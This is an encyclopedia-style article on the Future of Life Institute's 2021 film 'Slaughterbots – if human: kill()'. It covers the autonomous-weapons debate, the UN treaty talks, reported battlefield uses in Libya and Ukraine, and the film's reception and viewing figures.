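# Slaughterbots – if human: kill(), the Future of Life Institute's 2021 film on autonomous weapons

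## The 2017 film and the treaty talks, 2013 to 2021

*Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* is a short fictional film about autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, released it on 30 November 2021, two weeks before a United Nations conference that could open treaty negotiations. The film shows autonomous weapons spreading from armies to criminals and terrorists, and FLI used it to ask states to ban weapons of this kind that target people. It is the sequel to the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, which FLI also funded.

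### Autonomous weapons and the CCW

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, defines it in almost the same words. The definition does not require consciousness or malice. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who initiated the first film, compares the weapon to a chess program in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), his article about the campaign in Issues in Science and Technology. People write the program and start it, but they do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. Similarly, whoever launches an autonomous weapon does not choose its specific targets, because that choice depends on what the machine's camera picks up later.

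A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person steers it and decides when to fire. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of US policy on autonomy in weapons, asked what would follow if a Predator, a large US military drone, could run itself the way a driverless car does. Without pilots, one person can launch any number of weapons at once, and the defender has no radio link to jam.

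The category of autonomous weapons has no clear boundary. Scharre told Michigan Public (2018) that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles on their own, while a human at a console can switch them off. He counts these as simple autonomous weapons. Russell leaves them out of his case because they target missiles, not people.

FLI's stated commitment, which Longreads quotes, is to "reducing extreme risks from transformative technologies", artificial intelligence above all. It took up autonomous weapons in July 2015 with an open letter calling for a ban. The letter drew the signatures of 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people. It also drew an objection that has followed the campaign ever since. Tegmark (2015), in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, reported that a former US army officer had called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". (Max Tegmark,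 a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a co-founder of FLI.)

States discuss these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty to which members can add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 they added one that banned blinding lasers pre-emptively, a precedent that Human Rights Watch (2021) and other supporters of a new treaty often cite. The members took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and had held three informal meetings of experts by 2016, according to *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016). They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), which prepares texts for the states. The states themselves decide whether to negotiate new rules, usually at a periodic Review Conference.

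The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty by continuing to object, even if it persuades no others.

### The 2017 film

Russell addressed the CCW in 2015 and came away convinced that slides would not be enough. The *Terminator* films were part of the problem. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell recalled a very senior US defence official giving the serious assurance that autonomous weapons were not going to take over the world like Skynet, the hostile computer system in those films. Nobody in the campaign had been worried about that. Russell wrote a one-page treatment for a video. The British company Space Digital turned it into a script, little of which was Russell's, and FLI provided the funding. Some early viewers misattributed the film, including Cobb (2017), who credited it in *The serious stuff* to the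 Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organisations.

The 2017 film runs for just under eight minutes and opens as a product launch. The chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, presents a palm-sized drone to a live audience in the style of Steve Jobs. The drone carries cameras, facial recognition and three grams of explosive in a shaped charge, which directs the force of the blast forward. It dodges an attempt to catch it, then dives at a mannequin and leaves a small hole in the forehead. The audience claps and laughs. "Let's watch what happens when the weapons make the decisions," the chief executive says, in a line that Vice quotes, and a screen shows the drones killing a group of men. He says, without evidence, that they are "all bad guys". He then tells the audience that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city.

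In the second storyline, nobody claims responsibility for the attacks. Drones break into the US Capitol and kill senators from only one party. Others hunt down student activists at universities in several countries. Larger drones blow holes in walls to let the small ones in. At the end, Russell appears as himself for about forty seconds and tells viewers that the film combines and miniaturises technologies that already exist. He says that AI could benefit humanity enormously, even in defence, but that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom.

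The film's production team came up with the word "slaughterbot" as one of ten or fifteen names people might use for such weapons once they were common. The campaign has since used it for any autonomous weapon that identifies, selects and kills people. All the drones on screen are computer-generated, but many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real.

Russell told Crowder that the film had a specific aim, which was to show that autonomy alone is enough to make a weapon one of mass destruction, "because you can launch as many as you want." Russell compared this to how Google serves a billion customers without a billion employees, since the software contains a loop and anyone who needs more capacity buys more hardware. In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell roughly estimated that if three grams of explosive are enough to kill at close range, a standard shipping container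 could hold a million weapons, and that a swarm could pick out all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or everyone in an ethnic group. Until then, much of the campaign had focused on machines hitting the wrong people, such as children with toy guns. Russell came to see that focus as a strategic mistake, and in the film the drones hit exactly the people their senders chose.

FLI and Russell released the film in November 2017, and it soon had millions of views. They also screened it in Geneva during the expert group's first meeting, on 13–17 November. The Russian ambassador responded angrily to Russell's presentation there, asking, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" The ambassador said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

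### The dispute over feasibility

The ambassador's estimate for a single weapon had little support. Russell thought that a good team could, within a few months, build a quadcopter that could enter a building, recognise a particular person's face and hand them a rose. A wartime crash programme might reach mass production in under two years. Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* notes that Russia's Kalashnikov Group had announced work on a camera-equipped machine gun that July.

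The Swiss government tested one part of the film's scenario. In April 2018 the Swiss Drone and Robotics Centre, a unit of the defence ministry, set off a 3-gram shaped charge against a model of a human head. It concluded that the injuries would leave very little chance of survival. The result confirms the film's most modest physical claim, which critics had hardly contested. Lee, a specialist in the ethics of security at the University of Portsmouth, had already granted in The Conversation that a 3-gram charge to the head could kill. The test did not examine whether a palm-sized drone can bring the charge to the forehead of a moving person, or what a hundred thousand such drones would cost.

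Early estimates of the cost were far apart. Lee thought developing such weapons for mass use would be beyond terrorist organisations and most militaries, but gave no figures. In *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017), Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also ran a small drone company, sketched a rough design and estimated that $10 million would be enough to start producing slaughterbots for about $200 each. At that price, the film's $25 million order would buy 125,000 drones. The sales pitch's arithmetic is therefore not absurd, since that many drones could kill half of a city of 250,000 people if nothing stopped them and each one found and killed somebody.

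Scharre, by then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on 22 December. Scharre thought the film was very effective propaganda but that its argument failed. According to the article, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes at length in *Slaughterbots*, the film assumes four things: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. Scharre rated these assumptions from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Scharre wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and that "something as simple as chicken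 wire" would stop the ones in the film. Against drones that blast through walls, Scharre suggested layered defences, with further barriers behind the first.

Russell had told Crowder a few weeks earlier that no effective countermeasure was known outside classified work. The Navy's laser could engage only one fairly large drone at a time, and designers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses. Russell has also argued that reliability hardly matters, since an attacker can send three weapons where one might fail. If each weapon works 80 percent of the time and failures are independent, all three would fail less than once in a hundred attempts. But failures caused by a net are not independent, because it stops the third drone for the same reason as the first. Scharre's chicken wire is therefore a better reply on this point than it sounds, though netting that can protect a barracks mostly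 can't cover a street full of people. Weaver, who feared that slaughterbots were coming, thought civilian places the hardest to protect, because police cannot fire lasers or bullets over a city and cannot pay a million dollars for each system.

The war in Ukraine has since tested small-drone defences on a scale that neither side of the 2017 debate had in mind. Nets have become serious equipment, and the Modern War Institute's *Missiles, Guns, Lasers, and Nets* recommends them as a layer of US defences. Yet Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine still cannot protect its troops or its rear, despite having built an integrated, layered system. *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that 75 percent of drones never reach their targets but still calls the weapon strategically decisive. It adds that many of the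 defences exploit radio links and human guidance, which autonomy would remove. Scharre was therefore right that countermeasures exist, but Russell had the stronger case on whether they are enough. The comparison is loose, however, because many of these drones have human pilots and attack vehicles and refineries rather than individuals identified by their faces.

Russell, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn replied to Scharre point by point in IEEE Spectrum in January 2018. They focused on scale, and still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They also thought the historical record was evidence against Scharre's doubts about a ban. Scharre (2018) answered in February in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, and partly conceded the point about terrorists. Within a few weeks, non-state attackers had sent 13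 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker. Scharre expected more such attacks, larger and with more autonomy, and eventually swarms, but nothing large enough to count as mass destruction. Scharre declined to reargue the other points. In the opening that CNAS posted, Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and how institutions react to technology.

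Russell and Scharre seem to have ended the exchange closer together than the titles of the articles suggest. Neither man thought that terrorists would build swarms in a garage. Russell told Crowder that anyone who makes a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, and that autonomy becomes necessary only at tens of thousands. The film's scenario therefore depends on states, or companies that sell to them, producing the weapons in bulk and then losing control of some. Russell expected this to happen unless there was a treaty, while Scharre expected that governments would not want such a stockpile or let terrorists have it.

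Lee also questioned why anyone would bother with such weapons. Killers in Rwanda murdered 850,000 people in three months in 1994, mainly with machetes and garden tools, and terrorists in Europe have used ordinary vehicles. A reader's comment under *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* makes the same objection to drones at $500 each. The objection is strong where the aim is to kill people at random, but Rwanda is an awkward example because those killings were selective and needed a very large number of willing participants. Scharre, a critic of the film, said on FLI's podcast that it was a "very, very valid" concern that autonomous weapons could free a dictator from depending on soldiers who may refuse to fire on their own people. The murder of students in the film is closer to that case than to a terrorist massacre.

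### The talks by autumn 2021

The expert group's first meeting ended with an agreement to keep talking, which Russell called a small victory. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, supported a ban. France and Germany proposed a weaker measure, a political declaration that humans must keep meaningful control over lethal attacks, but it gained little momentum. Russell thought the chance of a ban within ten years was less than 50 percent.

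In late 2019, Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, some of them from the military, to a meeting at his house in Boston. Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the group seemed to make no progress until it discussed compromises. One was to ban only small weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload, on the model of the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Such a rule would have banned the drones of the 2017 film but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought it better than nothing, but feared that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

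By the expert group's session of September and October 2021, states agreed that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons but were split over whether those laws are enough. Human Rights Watch reported that most states that gave a view wanted a new treaty, and counted at least 20 individual countries and the Non-Aligned Movement as supporters. India, Russia and the United States were the most prominent opponents, and the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. China took no clear position on whether existing law was adequate. Portugal suggested compiling the rules already in force. Several opponents of a treaty welcomed that idea, but the Philippines dismissed it as a "distraction".

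Because the CCW decides by consensus, the majority could not secure a mandate to negotiate at the Sixth Review Conference, due on 13–17 December, unless every objector stood aside. Human Rights Watch was already urging states to start negotiations elsewhere if the conference failed. The expert group had one more session before the conference, from 2 to 8 December. FLI released the sequel it had commissioned to the 2017 film two days before that session opened.

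## What the 2021 film shows, and the events behind its scenes

Space Film & VFX of Manchester, which made the 2017 film, also made the sequel. According to Prolific North's *Space Film & VFX releases sequel to viral film Slaughterbots*, the company developed the script, filmed in Hungary, Dubai and the UK, and finished post-production and visual effects, all within seven weeks. Work must therefore have begun by mid-October 2021, about when the rifle-carrying robot dog behind one of the scenes first appeared in public.

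The title is a line of pseudocode, which is code written for people rather than computers to read, though this line is very close to working Python. The instruction after the colon runs only if the condition before it is true. The brackets mark "kill" as a function, a routine defined elsewhere in the program and run on demand. They are empty, so the function receives no further information, and nothing in the line depends on who the person is or what they are doing.

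Real autonomous weapons work in roughly this way. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, told states in August 2021 that the surroundings trigger such a weapon when they match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. Rešlová includes the statement among the documents collected for law students in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The film's title gives the profile as "human", but the weapons in the film select targets more narrowly.

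### The scenes and their models

The film cuts between fictional incidents and fictional news clips. The journalist David Hambling described the incidents for Forbes and named real events behind four of them. The American Military University's *‘If Human, Kill’* reprints his article. Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* also describes scenes in which drones and armed robots use facial recognition to kill political protesters and police, and assassinate scientists.

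In the film, fictional developers and military leaders defend the weapons as purely military technology, promise regime change without body bags, and see no risk of the weapons falling into the wrong hands. As Hambling notes, nobody explains which states should be trusted with the weapons, or what would keep them away from militant groups.

In one scene, an autonomous weapon in a parked car shoots voters at a polling station. Hambling compares it to the gun that killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's chief military nuclear scientist, in November 2020. Iranian agents working for the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, had parked a pickup truck containing a machine gun, several cameras and enough explosive to destroy the evidence. But a person fired the gun. According to The Media Line's *Mossad Used Remote-controlled Gun To Kill Iranian Scientist*, the assassin was at a computer screen more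 than 1,000 miles away. The Jerusalem Post's *Mossad assassinated Iran's chief nuke scientist with remote AI gun* confirmed that part of the story, which the New York Times had first reported.

Artificial intelligence helped with the aiming. The operator saw the scene 1.6 seconds late, according to Futurism, and software corrected for the delay and for the movement of Fakhrizadeh's car. Facial recognition helped ensure that the gun hit only him, and his wife survived. The gun was still not an autonomous weapon, because people had picked the victim in advance and one of them aimed and fired. The film's version also uses a parked vehicle but has no operator. Fakhrizadeh's killing is presumably also the basis for the murdered scientists that Axios mentions.

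The bank robbers in the film are four-legged robots with assault rifles, modelled on the robot dog with a sniper rifle that the US company Ghost Robotics showed in October 2021. Hambling calls that robot non-autonomous, but FLI was less sure. Jones (2021), in *FLI December 2021 Newsletter*, reported the company's denial that the robot was fully autonomous and added that the extent of its autonomy remained unclear. The same newsletter described an Australian order for an armed robot vehicle, the Jaeger-C, which keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link. FLI took this to mean that the vehicle could operate with no human in control, but that doesn't quite follow, since a vehicle can drive itself through jamming without deciding whom to shoot.

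For the scene in which a drone hits aircraft on the ground, Hambling cites only "real-life events in Saudi Arabia". The attackers were probably the Houthi rebels of Yemen, whom he lists among the groups that already make extensive use of armed drones. Nothing suggests that their drones chose their own targets. Most drones before the latest models either had a pilot or flew to preset coordinates, which are enough to hit a parked aircraft.

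Of the weapons in the film, the explosive quadcopters in the nightclub most closely resemble real ones. At an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2021, the Emirati arms company EDGE presented its QX family of loitering munitions, which are drones that can wait in the air before diving onto a target and exploding. EDGE (2021) advertised algorithms that "target and strike" with an accuracy of one metre "circular error probable", meaning that half of all strikes land within a metre of the aim point. The smallest model weighs 3 kilograms and carries half a kilogram, according to Defense News' *Edge Group unveils kamikaze drones at IDEX* (2021). That is more than 160 times the charge in the 2017 film, so a miss by a metre would save almost no one in a crowded room. But the QX drones have no facial recognition, and the company's description does not specify whether a person approves each target.

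### Libya and the claim of battlefield use

Nobody has shown that any of these four weapons chose a human target by itself, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) presented the film as a sequel to real events. Its press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), says that although critics had found the 2017 scenario unrealistic, slaughterbots have since "been used on the battlefield". The release doesn't name the battlefield. Hambling wrote more cautiously that such drones "may already have been used in Libya".

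The Libyan story comes from a UN Panel of Experts, which reported to the Security Council in March 2021. A year earlier, the forces of the UN-backed Government of National Accord had broken out of Tripoli with Turkish equipment, and the troops of their opponent, Khalifa Haftar, had retreated. The panel wrote that the retreating convoys were hunted down by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

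The "or" means that the panel did not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2, let alone a death. It described drones that could strike without a link, but did not establish that they had done so. James Vincent of The Verge, whose analysis Rešlová also reprints, took a later sentence about "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops. In the panel's text, the sentence seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, which would further weaken the evidence for human deaths. Even so, Vincent concluded only that the panel had suggested an autonomous attack on people could have happened. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, gives the same reading.

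The experts Vincent consulted disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning chose the targets, while Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that a drone able to work autonomously did not necessarily do so. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cites Turkish military sources who said the Kargu-2 had flown in Libya several times but never with permission to select targets. EurAsian Times reported that the chief executive of STM, the drone's manufacturer, insisted that an operator presses a button. Both the military and STM had an interest in denying that the drone chose its own targets. STM's own marketing, however, promises machine learning that works against vehicles and people, though manufacturers also exaggerate.

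It may never be known whether the Libya strike was autonomous. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that an autonomous drone looks exactly like a piloted one from the ground, and that even taking it apart will not always reveal what it can do. FLI's newsletter described another possible case, an Israeli drone swarm that found, selected and attacked Hamas militants in Gaza in 2021, but gave no details of who approved the strikes. In November 2021, the evidence supported saying only that an autonomous attack "may" have happened, and FLI's press release went further than that.

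### What the war in Ukraine has added

Stronger evidence came out in 2026, all of it about armies. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test from two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what their makers called "Terminator mode", without any link to an operator. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The drones' targeting rule was less selective than the one in the film's title, since it covered trucks as well as humans.

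The story depends on Kokhanovskyy, who sells drone technology and was speaking at an event the Ukrainian embassy hosted. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account and officially bars AI from the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). He has a commercial reason to exaggerate, although admitting to something that official policy forbids would be an unusual way to promote his products. If the account is true, it is the first publicly reported case of fully autonomous weapons killing people in combat.

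On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a model aeroplane, crashed into a wall on its way to a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian experts told the New York Times that operators had chosen the gas station and left the drone to find its exact target on arrival, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Drones used in such attacks had no antennas and carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Russia had not encrypted the one in the fatal drone, so the experts could read what it was trained to recognise.

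Much of this comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were genuine, but those photographs show two other drones from the Russian tests. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the Times article has no picture of the fatal drone's remains.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who supports a ban, doubted in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that the drone was fully autonomous, because humans had decided that it would attack gas cylinders and had pointed it at a particular station. He compared it to the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1980s that flies around until somebody switches on an air defence radar, then crashes into it. The comparison is fair, but the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers both, since neither weapon's operator picks the specific object that it hits.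 The Zaporizhzhia drone was not a slaughterbot, because its software selected gas cylinders and the people died because they were nearby.

Armies have moved closer to what the film shows. Russia and Ukraine have both tested weapons that choose targets, and Ukraine may have used them against people. But the attackers in the film's polling station, bank and nightclub scenes are criminals or terrorists, and no public evidence shows any such group using a weapon that selected its own victims. These groups do use piloted drones. Jones cited Mexican cartels, which use them to attack rival gangs and security forces, and the failed attempt to kill the Iraqi prime minister with a small explosive drone in November 2021. In June 2026 the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* described autonomous weapons as "already a reality", but referred to their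 use by armed groups and criminal organisations in the future tense.

### The argument from price to proliferation

Tegmark told Axios that he was worried about the weapons in the film because they are "so small and cheap that they can proliferate". Once they are widely available, he argued, they are "mainly going to be used by civilians on civilians".

The first stage has proved fairly accurate on price but less so on size. The part that chose the target in Zaporizhzhia is a consumer product that Nvidia sells to students and start-ups. One person can easily carry a Molniya or a QX-1, but neither would fit in a palm or get through a window unnoticed.

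Tegmark argued that cheap weapons do not always spread. He told Hambling that biological weapons are "really easy to make" but that stigma and controls have still prevented their widespread use. He therefore expected a ban to work, and suggested that it would push legitimate drone manufacturers to vet their large customers. The Jetson modules complicate that plan. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but Russia got them anyway, evidently through the resale market that Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) mentions. Vetting large orders of finished drones would be easier than tracking single computers, and it might stop somebody who wants ten thousand weapons, though probably not somebody who wants five.

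The film's officers promise that military technology will stay with the military, but later scenes show it leaking out. In Zaporizhzhia, an army instead built its weapon around a module sold commercially. A criminal group would still need the software, which in this case meant terrain images for navigation and training on pictures of the target. The nightclub attack in the film requires only short-range quadcopters. In 2021 Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told Defense News that armed groups could already get these with increasingly advanced algorithms, but that few countries had the technology for a fast, long-range munition that decides on its own attacks.

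The last stage, from availability to use, has the least evidence behind it. Most of the crimes in the film could be carried out with piloted drones, as Russell had granted in 2017 for any attack with a few dozen drones, because places like nightclubs aren't protected by radio jamming. The advantage of autonomy for a small group would be a better chance of escaping blame. Jones made that point about the attack in Baghdad, and also claimed that the prime minister "would likely have died" if the drone had been autonomous. That is a guess, and it assumes that autonomous drones perform better than they do.

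The UNIDIR commentary instead predicted that the first users would be those who would accept a highly imperfect weapon and cared little about harm to bystanders, rather than the rich states that lead in developing the technology. Five years later that looks roughly right, except that the risk-takers have been states fighting a war. Nothing so far supports Tegmark's "mainly", but his fear that civilians could get hold of the weapons is better supported now than it was in 2021.

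### Arthur Holland Michel's objection

Hambling also asked Arthur Holland Michel, an associate researcher at UNIDIR, about the film. Michel welcomed the attention but complained that both films show autonomous weapons as accurate and precise, when real ones are crude and unreliable. On screen, the machines easily tell adults from children and armed people from unarmed ones. Hambling drew the uncomfortable conclusion that viewers might want such weapons, because they seem better at sparing civilians than today's human-directed drone strikes. Michel thought that whether robots would ever be that good was very much an open question, and that they might prove too unreliable to deploy even under the existing laws of war.

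The evidence since then mostly supports Michel. The Zaporizhzhia drone hit a wall. The Ukrainian quadcopters, if the account is accurate, did not distinguish between people at all. Three weeks after releasing the film, FLI itself published another example. A US Air Force targeting algorithm that its developers thought was right 90 percent of the time turned out to be right about 25 percent of the time after a small change in conditions, and it still reported high confidence in its answers. There is some evidence against Michel's view. Kramer writes that self-targeting drones can hunt for a given kind of object more precisely than a human pilot, and some experts want future weapons to carry AI so that they at least check what they are about to hit.

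FLI never fully committed to either view. Its newsletter treated the Air Force result as proof that humans must stay in control, while its film, like the first one, depends on machines that hit their intended targets. The closest thing to a reply to Michel is in FLI's recorded interview about the film. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, writes that Russell explains there why even use by "good actors" is "ultimately counterproductive". On that view, a weapon's precision is not reassuring, because others will copy the weapon.

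An algorithm that is wrong three times out of four is useless to an army that takes the laws of war seriously, but it may be good enough for someone who wants to kill people in a nightclub and doesn't care who they are. Unreliability deters only careful users. The film could have made this stronger argument by showing less reliable machines, and nobody would have mistaken it for a sales pitch.

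## Release, audience and reception, November and December 2021

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted the Geneva launch of the 2017 film (Kumar, 2017, *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter*). FLI released the 2021 film online, with a press release from Boston, and ran two weeks of publicity around it before the states met.

### The campaign around the film

In its press release of 30 November, the Future of Life Institute tied the film to the coming Review Conference. Tegmark warned that time was running out to keep "cheap weapons of mass destruction" away from anyone who wanted them. Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist who led FLI's work on autonomous weapons, gave a more hopeful reason for a ban. She argued that people think of biology as the science that cures diseases partly because states outlawed biological weapons, and that AI needs the same protection. This argument is useful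 for a campaign that relies on AI researchers, because it gives them something to gain from a ban and doesn't depend on the film's scenario coming true.

In the newsletter that announced the film, Jones asked readers to sign a new Amnesty International petition and demand that their country "choose humanity". FLI directed people who wanted to know more to the campaign website it had built for the 2017 launch. Over 200,000 people had visited the site in its first month and a half, according to FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018).

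In early December FLI added two longer videos, which it lists with the film in its *Press Materials*. In the first, an interview, Javorsky explains the aims of the film, Russell covers what the weapons can do, and Tegmark discusses good and bad uses of technology in general. The second is a panel discussion with Russell, Tegmark, Richard Moyes of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Maya Brehm of the ICRC. All four belonged to organisations or campaigns that wanted new binding rules, so the panel included no opponent of a treaty, and it did not explain why the United States objected.

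The BBC gave the campaign its largest platform outside social media. Russell was delivering that year's Reith Lectures, an annual BBC radio series, on *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. The second lecture, on AI in warfare, aired on 8 December, the last day of the expert group's session, and gave broadcasters a reason to cover autonomous weapons that week. Javorsky promoted the film on several BBC programmes around the same time, including Digital Planet on the World Service. The technology programme Click interviewed Javorsky and Russell for a segment that featured both films.

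### How many people watched

FLI said in its press release that the 2017 film had received over 70 million views, and three weeks later Jones reported that over 10 million people had watched the sequel. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the films' popularity, because the first counts views over about four years and the second counts people over a few weeks.

Earlier figures allow better comparisons. FLI published some in Kumar (2018), *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter*, and its annual reports, including the *2018 Annual Report* (2019). NTD's *Viral Killer Drones Video Gives Humanity a Dire Look* and an article by Kyle Mizokami for Popular Mechanics give counts for YouTube alone.

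| Film | Date of figure | Reported audience | Platforms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Late November 2017 | Over 1.3 million views | YouTube | NTD |
| 2017 | 18 January 2018 | Over 35 million views | Several | Kumar |
| 2017 | February 2018 | Around 60 million views | Several | Future of Life Institute |
| 2017 | February 2019 | An estimated 70 million views | Several | Future of Life Institute |
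| 2021 | 8 December 2021 | Over 2 million views | YouTube | Popular Mechanics |
| 2021 | 21 December 2021 | Over 10 million "people" | YouTube, Facebook and Twitter | Jones |

FLI was already giving the 70 million estimate in February 2019, so it is not really a four-year total. FLI probably kept repeating an old number, though the film may instead have found almost no new viewers in the next three years. The earlier figures are rough too. They rise by 25 million in a few weeks at the start of 2018 and then by only 10 million in a year, so the 35 million was probably out of date when FLI published it.

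Jones gave the sequel's figure as a number of "people", but it is probably a number of views, since adding up three platforms counts anyone who watched on two of them twice. The figure may also be older than the newsletter's date of 21 December, because one passage mentions the Review Conference as being "next week", which would put the count no later than 12 December.

The sequel passed two million views on YouTube within eight days, while the 2017 film had about 1.3 million after at least nine. The comparison may be a little unfair to the older film, which was on YouTube more than once. FLI links to a different YouTube page from the one in *Space Digital produces US hit short film ‘Slaughterbots’*, a notice from MediaCityUK, the media district where the producers had their offices.

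Across all platforms, the 2017 film was probably ahead at the same point after release. Kumar's figure of 35 million views covers about nine and a half weeks, or 3.7 million a week. The sequel averaged about 3.3 million a week if Jones's figure was current, and much more if it was ten days old. Viral videos tend to get most of their views early, so the first film probably started faster than its average suggests. But the gap was much smaller than seven to one. Even if all 35 million views had come in the first three weeks, the ratio would have been three and a half to one.

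Most of the older film's audience watched it somewhere other than its main YouTube page, which had a little over two million views by January 2018. FLI says this is because dozens and perhaps hundreds of organisations shared the film. FLI also received more than 60 requests to use the film or clips from it for news sites, documentaries, classrooms and museum displays. In early 2020, Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, linked to the film in a tweet calling for a global ban.

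The press release for the sequel also said that the first film had "won awards at Cannes", which most readers will take to mean the film festival. According to the 2018 annual report, the film won a gold medal for best viral film of the year at the Cannes Corporate Media & TV Awards, a separate competition.

### What reviewers said

Most of the coverage took the 2021 film as FLI had intended. Axios called it "horrific" and told readers to imagine AK-47s that aim themselves, rather than Skynet. The headline of Mizokami's article in Popular Mechanics said the video explained why the UN "must ban" slaughterbots. Will Knight covered the film in Wired, under a headline that said autonomous weapons "are here". According to Jones, Politico recommended the film as the best way to understand the dangers and what could be done about them.

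Hambling's Forbes article, which AMU reprints, contained more original reporting and included Michel's objection that the machines on screen are too accurate. It ended with Elon Musk's entire response on Twitter, "Yikes." Musk was not a disinterested viewer, since he sat on FLI's advisory board, as Prolific North noted, and had funded the $2 million in research grants that FLI awarded in 2018.

Some outlets did little more than pass on the campaign's material. Rocking Robots, a robotics news site, quoted the ICRC as saying that the world need not accept "an inevitable future with Slaughterbots", but "Slaughterbots" is FLI's word and the sentence was probably FLI's too. Axios repeated the campaign's least secure factual claim, that such weapons were already in use on battlefields, and qualified it only with "reportedly".

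The first film had drawn a larger and more quarrelsome response in 2017. FLI counted about 100 articles on it in the last seven weeks of that year. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, noted discussions at major think tanks, including Scharre's. The sequel prompted no comparable exchange, and the closest was Michel's few sentences in Forbes. One likely reason is that Russell and Scharre had already had the argument in print. The UN report on Libya had also made it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

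The first film's critics had also disliked its tone. Lee, in *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?*, warned that an overactive imagination risks "panic and distress". Matt McFarland of CNN thought the debate had become sensationalistic, since campaigners who wrote about "armed quadcopters" in 2015 were talking about "slaughterbots" two years later. The Daily Mail compared the film to the panic that H. G. Wells's stories caused, and the film's director, Stewart Sugg, quotes that line on his website. The sequel is at least as violent, but the objection to frightening people hardly came up again.

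### Whether fiction changes opinions on killer robots

Researchers have paid very little attention to the sequel. The most relevant studies are older and cover science fiction in general or the campaign's vocabulary.

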